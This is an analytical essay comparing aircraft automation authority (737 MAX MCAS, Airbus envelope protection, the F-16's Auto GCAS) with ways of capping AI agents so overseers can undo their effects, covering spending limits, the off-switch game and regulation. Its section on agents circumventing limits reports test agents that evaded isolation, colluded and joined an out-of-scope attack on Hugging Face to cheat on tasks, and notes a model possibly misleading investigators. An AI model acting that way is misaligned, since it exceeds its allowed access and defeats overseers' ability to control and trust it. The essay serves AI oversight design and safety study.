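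The airliner version is weaker because it lets a system meet the requirement in either of two ways. Under section 25.672, the FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970), pilots must be able to counteract a failure initially by switching the system off or by overriding it with the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. A system that no pilot can overpower could satisfy this requirement if the crew can switch it off. Boeing's original safety case relied heavily on the crew switching MCAS off. The first MCAS more clearly failed the section's separate requirement that the aircraft remain controllable after a single failure.

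A separate rule, *Flight guidance system* (section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations), covers airliner autopilots. It requires that each pilot have a quick disconnect button on the control wheel, and that a malfunction not cause a hazardous change of flight path if the pilot responds within a reasonable time. The autopilot also must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes against it.

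The FAA added that last requirement after several accidents. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), the proposal that led to the present rule, begins with the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot, set to climb away, trimmed the stabilizer nose-up. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The FAA uses the term "jackknife" for this condition, in which the stabilizer and elevator work against each other. In the MAX accidents the directions were reversed, with MCAS trimming the stabilizer nose-down while the crews pulled the nose up.

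An autopilot that the pilot can overpower can still be dangerous, because if it suddenly disconnects while the pilot is pushing hard against it, the pilot's own force can upset the aircraft. In 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 worried that the aircraft would descend through its assigned altitude, pulled on the column and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g, then oscillated, and four people were injured.

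The FAA thought it unwise to ban overriding the autopilot, because an override might be a crew's last resort after a failure or in an emergency maneuver. It decided to treat an override as a normal event, so an autopilot that disconnects when overridden must not disturb the flight path more than slightly. A member of the industry working group objected that this could make overriding look like an ordinary way to disconnect an autopilot. The FAA clarified that overriding was not the preferred method but kept the stricter standard. This was the right choice, because pilots will push on the controls in an emergency whatever the manual recommends.

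The override requirement presumably didn't apply to MCAS, because MCAS runs only when the autopilot is off. But the FAA had described the hazard in detail 13 years before it certified the MAX.

### The tanker's MCAS

Boeing had already built a more restrained MCAS. The KC-46A Pegasus, a US Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767 airliner, had the function before the MAX did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compared the two, and the revised MAX can be set beside them:

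| | KC-46 tanker | First MAX version | Revised MAX version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer movements | One per activation | Repeated | One per high-AOA event |
| Nose-down power | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, adding up | Up to 2.5 degrees, with a limit on the total |
| AOA sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, unless one has a detected fault |
| Pulling back on the controls | Switches MCAS off | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

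Boeing's redesign brought the MAX close to the tanker in the first three rows. Boeing couldn't easily copy the fourth, because the MAX's MCAS is supposed to act while the pilot is pulling back. The committee gives no figure for the tanker's nose-down limit, so it is hard to say how much weaker the tanker's MCAS is.

The comparison makes the first MAX version harder to excuse, since Boeing clearly knew how to build these limits. Under Boeing's own requirements for the MAX, MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery" and should not interact objectionably with the piloting. Both are good principles, but neither limits how far the stabilizer may move. A requirement that the elevator always be able to overcome MCAS would have been much easier to test.

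The FAA might have asked for a limit on MCAS's power if it had looked more closely. Its staff write "issue papers" on unusual features of a new design, and there were 88 for the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA had written one on this new use of the stabilizer, it would probably have identified the stabilizer's potential to overpower the elevator.

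### Airbus envelope protection

Airbus took a different approach with the A320, which entered service in 1988. Its pilots use a sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers won't carry out a command that would take the aircraft outside set limits. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the highest angle of attack the software allows, which is slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls. The software also limits the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load on the airframe to 2.5 g.

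These limits are called envelope protection, after the "flight envelope", the range of speeds, angles and loads in which an aircraft can safely fly. They reverse the MAX's rule, because the pilot cannot exceed them with any amount of force.

The case for Airbus's flight-envelope protections is strongest in an emergency near the ground. A wing gives its greatest lift just before it stalls, so a pilot climbing to avoid a mountain needs to fly close to the stall without stalling. On a conventional airliner, the pilot must pull until the stick shaker starts, ease off and pull again, probably while frightened. On an Airbus, the pilot can pull all the way back and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of the stall.

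The NTSB found that this protection helped when an A320 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese had disabled both engines. The captain could pull fully back without risking a stall. But the NTSB found that another feature of the software had weakened the aircraft's nose-up response just before it hit the water, so the captain didn't get all the available lift.

Critics point out that a pilot may occasionally need to exceed a limit. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, twice what an Airbus would permit. The maneuver damaged the tail, but everyone survived. Defenders can fairly answer that envelope protection would probably have prevented the dive.

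Boeing chose a compromise for the 777, its first airliner with electronic flight controls. As the aircraft approaches a stall, the software warns the pilot by making the control column harder to pull, but a determined pilot can overcome the resistance. This lets a pilot exceed the limit for a good reason, but it also lets a confused pilot keep pulling toward a stall.

The FAA saw safety benefits in full envelope protection, and in 2004 it considered requiring autopilots to provide it. The agency decided that the benefits did not justify the cost, because most of the relevant accidents and incidents involved speed. It proposed only that autopilots keep the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly.

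### Qantas Flight 72

Envelope protection depends on accurate data about where the aircraft is in its envelope. On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false AOA spikes by pushing the nose down.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board, including nine crew members, were injured, 12 of them seriously.

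The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, and for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It then recovered normally, after descending 690 feet. Less than three minutes later the same thing happened less violently, and the computers again did not respond to the pilot's input for at least two seconds.

The A330's computers compared readings from three AOA sensors and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed greatly from the other values, the computers ignored the new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike well, but if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as valid.

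The ATSB found that peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed this weakness. Airbus later rewrote the software that handled the AOA data but kept the protection itself. Keeping it was reasonable because the fault lay in how the computers filtered their data, and removing the protection would have exposed passengers to stalls that it prevents.

The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and judged the rate acceptable. Certification guidance allows roughly one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours. But a single event can't establish the rate precisely. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about one in 6 million hours.

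A rule that the pilot must be able to overpower the automation would have helped little here. People hit the ceiling within about two seconds, and the FAA's guidance for autopilot failures in cruise allows three seconds before a pilot starts to respond. The captain responded much faster, but even full control through the sidestick would probably not have prevented most of the injuries. When automation can move an aircraft this fast, designers also have to limit the size or speed of the first movement, as they do in helicopters.

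### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and at night or in cloud a pilot can lose track of which way is up. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond by pulling the wrong way.

The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for these cases. It works as follows:

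1. The computer locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. While that path clears the ground by a set margin, the system leaves the pilot alone.
4. When the margin is about to disappear, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

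The system can't wait for a pilot to respond. By a rough calculation, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots needs about 1,600 feet to pull out at 5 g, and it loses another 600 feet for every second of delay. A three-second delay in recognizing the danger would more than double the height required.

The developers ranked preventing a collision third among the system's aims, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits to begin a recovery until almost the last moment, when a pilot in control would already have pulled up. A conscious pilot can also cancel the recovery.

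The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. By July 2019, Lockheed Martin credited it with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots, and the count has risen since. In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet until the system pulled it out, and the student woke up and flew home.

Counting saves takes some judgment, because a pilot who was late to react might have recovered unaided, though an unconscious pilot almost certainly would not have. The record is therefore good evidence that automation should sometimes be stronger than the pilot, at least for a few seconds.

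### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, a more general method that engineers use when they want the benefits of a complicated controller they can't fully verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. ASTM International published a standard for using runtime assurance in aircraft in 2017.

A complicated controller, which on the F-16 is the human pilot, normally flies the aircraft. A much simpler monitor checks each command before the aircraft carries it out. If a command would put the aircraft in a state where a simple backup controller could no longer keep it safe, the monitor rejects the command and hands control to the backup.

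The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches actual danger. Suppose a drone is flying toward a wall. It must switch to the backup, which brakes, while the remaining distance is still at least:

**v² / 2a + v × t + e**

Here *v* is the drone's speed, *a* is how hard it can brake, *t* is the time between checks, and *e* is the largest error in the measured distance. At 10 meters per second, with braking of 5 meters per second squared, a check every tenth of a second and an error of up to 2 meters, the drone needs 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 meters. At 20 meters per second, it needs 44 meters. At the lower speed, a drone 8 meters from the wall can no longer stop in time.

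This method is attractive because engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. These can be simple enough to check thoroughly, and the drone should stop in time however badly the main controller behaves. But the proof assumes that the sensor error never exceeds *e* and that the brakes work as expected. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 20 meters, engineers must either keep the drone far from every wall or accept that the guarantee is false.

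### Limits based on strength and limits based on safety

A limit based on the pilot's strength doesn't depend on accurate sensor data. If MCAS can move the stabilizer only as far as the elevator can overcome, the pilot can keep control even if every AOA reading is wrong. However, someone still has to be conscious, understand that the nose is dropping, and pull back on the control column.

With a safe region, the automation can protect an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious or mistaken, and still leave a competent pilot alone until the aircraft nears the boundary. This works only if the automation correctly measures where the aircraft is and the designers have drawn the boundary in the right place. On Qantas 72, for example, the computers pushed the nose down when the aircraft was well inside its envelope.

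Designers can combine the two approaches. The MAX's maximum command limit is a simple monitor whose safe region is the range of stabilizer positions that a pilot can counter with the column.

### When should the automation win?

When the pilot and the automation disagree, which of them is probably wrong at that moment matters more than which is more reliable overall. Suppose, using made-up figures for the first MCAS, that an airliner approaches a stall in manual flight with the flaps up once in 10 million flights, and that a vane sticks at a high reading once in a million. In 10 million flights, MCAS would activate once for a real danger and ten times because of a bad vane. Even though the sensor almost never fails, a pilot who opposed MCAS would be right in ten cases out of eleven.

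The figures for a fighter may be different. If pilots passed out or became disoriented near the ground once in 100,000 flights, and Auto GCAS misfired once in a million, ten out of eleven activations would be correct. The consequences of a false activation also differ, because Auto GCAS usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, while MCAS takes it toward the ground.

Whether automation should be weaker than the pilot can depend on how much time the pilot has to react. A pilot has a few seconds to notice a slowly moving stabilizer and pull back, so it makes sense to let the pilot override the automation. An F-16 pilot in a steep dive may not have that long. But speed is a reason to give automation more power only if it is usually right, because fast automation also gives the pilot less time to correct its mistakes.

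Automation that can overpower the pilot is hardest to justify when it depends on fragile sensors. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged AOA sensors on US aircraft. In at least 25 cases in the United States, Canada and Europe, the damage caused cockpit alerts or emergencies. Such damage is rare among many millions of flights, but common compared with how often an airliner needs MCAS. On this evidence, keeping MCAS weaker than the pilot was clearly right, although the same rule would have made Auto GCAS useless.

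More sensors and better filtering can justify giving automation more power, but designers still have to decide what happens when the data fail. An Airbus normally drops some of its protections when its computers detect unreliable data. This avoids acting on false readings but leaves the pilots fully responsible for keeping the aircraft within safe limits. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and one of the pilots held the nose up until it stalled. All 228 people on board died. Regulators have since required airline pilots to practice recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

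## Could AI systems be kept weaker than the people overseeing them?

The revised MCAS can move the stabilizer no farther than a pilot can normally counter with the column. The same rule for an AI system would limit its total effect, during the time a person needs to notice a fault and act, to what that person can undo with the tools available.

The rule matters most for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks themselves, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. An agent can do harm before anyone has checked its actions, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions has little effect until somebody acts on the answer.

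### Slowing a system down or capping it

If a faulty system does damage at a steady rate, the rule is a simple inequality:

**r × T ≤ U**

Here *r* is the damage per unit of time, *T* is the time from the start of the fault until a person stops it, and *U* is the most the person can undo. Boeing's original analysis of MCAS had this form, with *T* set at three seconds. Boeing multiplied correctly but its value for *T* was too low, as one of its own test pilots had shown by taking more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer.

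The redesign removes *T* from the calculation. If *M* is the most the system can do in total before it has to stop, the condition becomes:

**M ≤ U**

A slow pilot then faces no more mistrim than a quick one.

AI developers have the same two options. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems typically work faster than people can react, and suggests reducing the speed or scope of their decisions to match what people can supervise. A cap on the total is usually safer than a lower speed because *T* is hard to know. *T* depends on how often someone looks, whether the fault is visible, and whether the person who sees it believes it.

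### What writers on AI have taken from the 737 MAX

Most writers who apply the 737 MAX case to AI draw lessons about organizations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how Boeing gave a minor function more and more authority while independent checks on it weakened. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work. Something similar could easily happen with AI agents. A company may let an agent read email, then send it, then spend money, and each step looks small compared with the last. After each one, somebody has to reassess whether people can still undo the worst case. Boeing did not even update its preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

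Stubblefield (2026), in the University of Michigan case study *Boeing 737 Max*, adds that regulators' knowledge can fall behind that of a technical industry until the industry itself does much of the oversight. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, drawing on the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, considers such social and managerial causes typical of accidents involving automation. It worries that most work on AI safety and policy does not yet approach safety with these causes in mind.

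Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, focuses more on the machine, faulting MCAS for ignoring how long pilots take to respond and for giving them no clear way to override it. Boeing did assume a response time, but the wrong one. Tallam wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from people, and also calls MCAS brittle because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from feedback. The charge of brittleness is partly right, because MCAS should not have kept pushing against pilots who were trimming the other way. But Boeing corrected this with another fixed rule, and a version that learned in flight would have been much harder to test.

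*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to stating the rule about total effect, because it lists the limit on repeated MCAS activation among the changes the FAA required.

It is doubtful whether MCAS counts as AI. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes it as AI because it makes automated decisions based on sensor data, but a thermostat also does that. MCAS follows a short set of rules that engineers wrote and can read, which is a large part of why they could limit it.

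### Why the limit was practical for MCAS

Five features of MCAS made the limit practical:

- It has only one action, moving the stabilizer.
- Engineers can measure its effect and the pilot's counterforce in the same terms, as a turning effect on the aircraft.
- They understand the physics well enough to predict both, and can check the predictions in flight.
- The program does not change from one flight to the next.
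- It acts only in manual flight, when a pilot is already at the controls.

Most AI agents lack most of these features.

An agent with access to a company's computers has thousands of possible actions, and a limit on one may only move the harm to another. If a company caps what its purchasing agent can pay but lets it sign contracts, the agent can still commit the company to far more than the cap. The MAX had a small version of this problem, since a processor fault could move the stabilizer without going through MCAS's logic. Boeing dealt with that by monitoring the trim commands themselves, whichever part of the software produced them. Agents' actions seldom pass through a single point like this, but a company can sometimes create one, for example by sending every payment through one account.

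People also need a common unit to compare an effect with its remedy. Dollars work well for payments, and deleted files are fairly easy to assess because a backup either restores them or it doesn't. But nobody can say how much apologizing makes up for an insulting message to a customer, because the two have no common unit.

Even with a good unit, the size of an action may say little about the damage. Moving the stabilizer twice as far has roughly twice the effect. An agent can rewrite a thousand lines of software harmlessly and then bring down a service by changing one. The FAA could fly the MAX with the stabilizer deliberately out of trim to check what pilots could handle, but few companies would let an agent damage a live service to see how long the repair takes. (Netflix did something close to this, by shutting down its own servers at random to make sure that the service survived.)

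Whether agents adapt depends on what counts as the program. Developers normally fix a language model's internal settings before release, so the model itself doesn't learn during use. But its behavior depends on everything it has read during the task, and some agents keep notes from earlier tasks. Developers also replace the model often. A test of one version in one setting is therefore a much less reliable guide to how an agent will behave next year than a test of MCAS is to how MCAS will behave.

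The biggest difference between MCAS and an AI agent is probably how soon a person notices a problem. In both accidents, the pilots could feel within seconds that something was pushing the nose down. People give a job to an agent so that they can do something else, and they may not look at the results for hours or days. Telling them to watch more closely is a poor solution. *Human-controllable AI* points out that attention fades when people monitor a reliable system, and that supervision can become a formality.

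### An agent that pays invoices

Payments are one of the better cases for the rule, because the harm is measured in dollars and the company can see every transaction. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to $1,000 per payment. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a fault makes the agent send $1,000 to the wrong account every minute, and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday. The table compares the $1,000 limit alone with the same limit plus a rule that stops the agent after $50,000 of payments that no person has reviewed.

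| Time | Limit per payment only | With a $50,000 total limit |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:50 p.m. | $50,000 | $50,000, and the agent stops |
| Friday, midnight | $360,000 | $50,000 |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | $3,780,000 | $50,000 |

The limit per payment repeats the error in the original MCAS, which limited each command but not their total, so several commands could together move the stabilizer to the end of its range.

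To set the total, the company has to know how much mistaken spending it can recover. If it can afford to lose $20,000 and its bank can recover 60 percent of mistaken payments, it loses 40 cents of every mistaken dollar, so the limit is $20,000 / 0.4, or $50,000. But the recoverable share probably falls over time as recipients spend the money. If nobody notices for a month and the bank can recover only 20 percent, the company loses $40,000, twice what it can afford. A cap stops the spending automatically, but the chance of getting the money back can still depend on how soon someone checks. A cautious company would use the lower recovery figure and set the limit at $25,000.

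The company must also decide what resets the count. If it resets at midnight, the agent can spend the full amount again each day. If it resets whenever a clerk approves any payment, approving a $10 invoice can restore the full limit while thousands of dollars in earlier payments remain unchecked. The original MCAS had much the same flaw, because a brief press of the trim switch made it ready to act again. It is safer for a review of $3,000 in payments to restore only $3,000 of the limit.

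A separate program should enforce an AI agent's spending limit, ideally at the bank. The agent shouldn't keep its own total, because a fault that makes it overspend could also make it miscount.

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show what can happen without an effective limit of this kind. The trading firm had installed new order-routing software on only seven of its eight servers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The eighth still contained an old function, which a reused setting switched back on. On August 1, the system made over four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute but only about $115 per trade, so a limit on the loss from any one trade would have had to be impractically low to help. Ninety-seven automated alerts had gone out before the market opened, but nobody acted on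 them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market-access rule already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset limits on their total credit or capital, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not linked that account to automated controls on the firm's overall exposure. Knight's software was not AI, but an AI agent that can trade or make payments could fail in the same way.

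### Where the rule breaks down

Some actions can't be undone. For example, nobody can make a stranger forget a published secret. The rule therefore requires a person to approve each action of this kind beforehand. Developers can also leave time for correction by adding a delay. An email program can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, and a computer can move files to a recycling folder before erasing them. The delay helps only if someone looks before it ends.

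Limiting each agent also doesn't limit their combined effect. Ten agents with $50,000 each can lose $500,000, and copies of the same model may well make the same mistake at the same time, just as two vanes can freeze together. A company can set a shared limit for its own agents, but not for other companies' agents. If a thousand firms use the same model to manage investments, their agents could together crash the market even if each sells only an amount that its owner could easily buy back.

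If an AI system convinces its overseer that a bad transfer is a good one, the overseer can still press the stop button but sees no reason to. Limiting the number of messages the system can send would help little, because one may be enough. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior at scale, among the abilities to monitor in the company's most advanced models. The accident crews had a comparable problem without any persuasion, because the faulty vane that triggered MCAS also gave them false stall warnings and conflicting airspeed readings.

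The rule also depends on someone eventually noticing the fault. If an agent writes software with a security hole too subtle for reviewers to spot, they may approve it, and the hole could remain for years. A spending limit can stop an agent before anyone notices a problem, but there is no obvious equivalent for mistakes that reviewers take for good work.

### When agents look for a way around

MCAS could malfunction, but it did not search for ways to move the stabilizer past its limit. AI agents can search for ways around a restriction, and many did in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organizations published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

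*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. According to the investigators, the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on its tasks and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

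The test created unusual pressure because many agents had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, so it doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary office work. But it is strong evidence that stating a boundary is not enough, even when an agent understands it. OpenAI had also tried to separate the agents technically, and the agents got around that too. A company that caps its agent's spending would therefore have to check whether the agent could reach the program that tracks the spending.

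The investigation itself depended on work that people couldn't fully check. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, and most were very long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A small share of the records also contained false entries that agents had made as experiments. Pilots who doubt their instruments can at least look at the trim wheel, but the investigators had no comparable second source for much of what they read.

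### Does a system have reason to accept correction?

If a limit might not hold, it would help if the system had a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a system would have such a reason. In the paper's model, a robot considers an action whose value to a person is *u*. The person knows *u*, but the robot has only an estimate of it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

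Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an invoice is genuine, in which case paying it is worth $100 to the company. There is a 30 percent chance that it is a duplicate, and paying it would cost $200. On average, the agent's options are worth:

- **Pay now:** 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = $10
- **Don't pay:** $0
- **Ask a clerk who is always right:** 0.7 × 100 = $70

Asking is best because the clerk stops the bad payments and lets the good ones through. This holds generally when the person always decides correctly:

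**E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)**

E means the average over everything the agent considers possible. On the left, the person chooses after learning *u*, and on the right, the agent chooses without knowing it. The left side is greater whenever the agent thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. So an agent that wants what the company wants but is unsure how to get it has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

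That reason weakens if the clerk makes mistakes. If the clerk makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 70 − 130*e* dollars, which beats paying at once as long as the clerk is wrong less than 46 percent of the time. But if the agent is 98 percent sure that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth $94 and asking is worth 98 − 102*e* dollars, so asking is better only if the clerk is wrong less than about 4 percent of the time.

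The more certain an agent is, the less reason it has to accept correction, even if its certainty is unjustified. The first MCAS was an extreme case because it treated a single angle-of-attack reading as fact. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, MCAS pushed it down again. A program designed on the reasoning of the off-switch game would have treated the pilot's repeated corrections as evidence that the reading was wrong.

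The result also depends on the agent sharing the person's goal. An agent that mainly aims to pass a test gains nothing from a person who would stop it from cheating. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that errors in how a robot models people's preferences can also remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. The game is useful for identifying the conditions under which a system would welcome correction, but engineers can't yet reliably build those conditions into a language model or check for them. An external limit is much easier to verify and works whatever the agent's goal, provided the agent can't get around it.

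### What written rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes a version of this idea law. Article 14 requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

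Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers stopping a system and reversing its output, but it sets no explicit limit on what the system may do before someone stops it. The first version of MCAS also had a stop procedure, which used two cutout switches. A regulator could still ask for a limit, because the article requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

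The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes three levels of AI: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 acts much more independently. The paper gives guidance only for the first two levels, and only for systems that finish learning before they enter service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Both agencies are starting with the kind of program that is easiest to test, which is sensible given how much harm MCAS caused as a fixed program relying on one sensor.

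*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of a stricter arrangement in air traffic control, where a controller can accept, modify or reject an AI system's recommendation, and supervisors can decide to switch the system off. A system that only makes recommendations has no direct effect until a controller acts, so the rule is easy to satisfy. However, the controller has to make every decision and may start accepting recommendations out of habit when traffic is heavy.

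Microsoft has taken a different approach by describing how its models should behave. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep people in meaningful control of very capable AI and to guide its model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Agents that followed the draft would have given up on the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test.

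Microsoft can't inspect such a disposition as it could a spending limit. It can train a model to accept shutdown and test whether it does, but the model may behave differently in untested situations. Even a model that accepts shutdown can still do damage until somebody orders it to stop. A cap limits that damage, and the cap is more likely to hold if the model doesn't look for ways around it, so developers need both the cap and the disposition.

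### What tight limits cost

The main argument against keeping AI weaker than its overseers is that people use AI agents because the agents do more than a person can check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off that has long concerned researchers of automation oversight. Overseers miss a machine's errors when they rely on it too much and end up doing everything themselves when they rely on it too little.

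If a company pays $500,000 a day in invoices averaging $1,000, a clerk who spends two minutes on each of the 500 invoices needs almost 17 hours. With a $25,000 limit, the payments agent also has to stop 20 times a day and wait for the clerk. This saves the company little work, and the clerk will be tempted to approve payments without reading them, which would make the limit meaningless.

Checking a random sample would help. If a fault affects 10 percent of the payments, a clerk who checks 50 of them has about a half-percent chance (0.9^50) of finding nothing wrong. The clerk could then release the whole day's payments after less than two hours' work. A sample that size would probably miss a single bad payment among the 500, so a limit per payment would still be useful. The company could also make more of its payments reversible. If its bank could always recover 90 percent of any mistaken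 payment, a limit of $200,000 would carry the same $20,000 loss.

A second objection is that the person may be wrong. In the invoice example, a clerk who errs 10 percent of the time lowers the average value of the 98-percent-sure agent's decisions from $94 to about $88. That is a good argument against making people approve every action of a reliable system, but a weaker one against a cap, which leaves the agent alone until its unreviewed actions add up to something the company can't afford. The 98 percent is also the agent's own estimate, and a fault could easily make that wrong too.

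Sometimes there is no time to ask anyone, as with the F-16's automatic pull-up. A program that defends a network may have to disconnect an infected computer within seconds, before the infection spreads. The rule allows this if staff can reconnect the computer later with little harm. If a false alarm disconnects an office laptop, someone loses an hour's work, but disconnecting the computer that runs a hospital's ventilators could kill a patient before anyone reconnects it. The hospital would need a different safeguard for that computer, such as a backup that keeps the ventilators running without the network.
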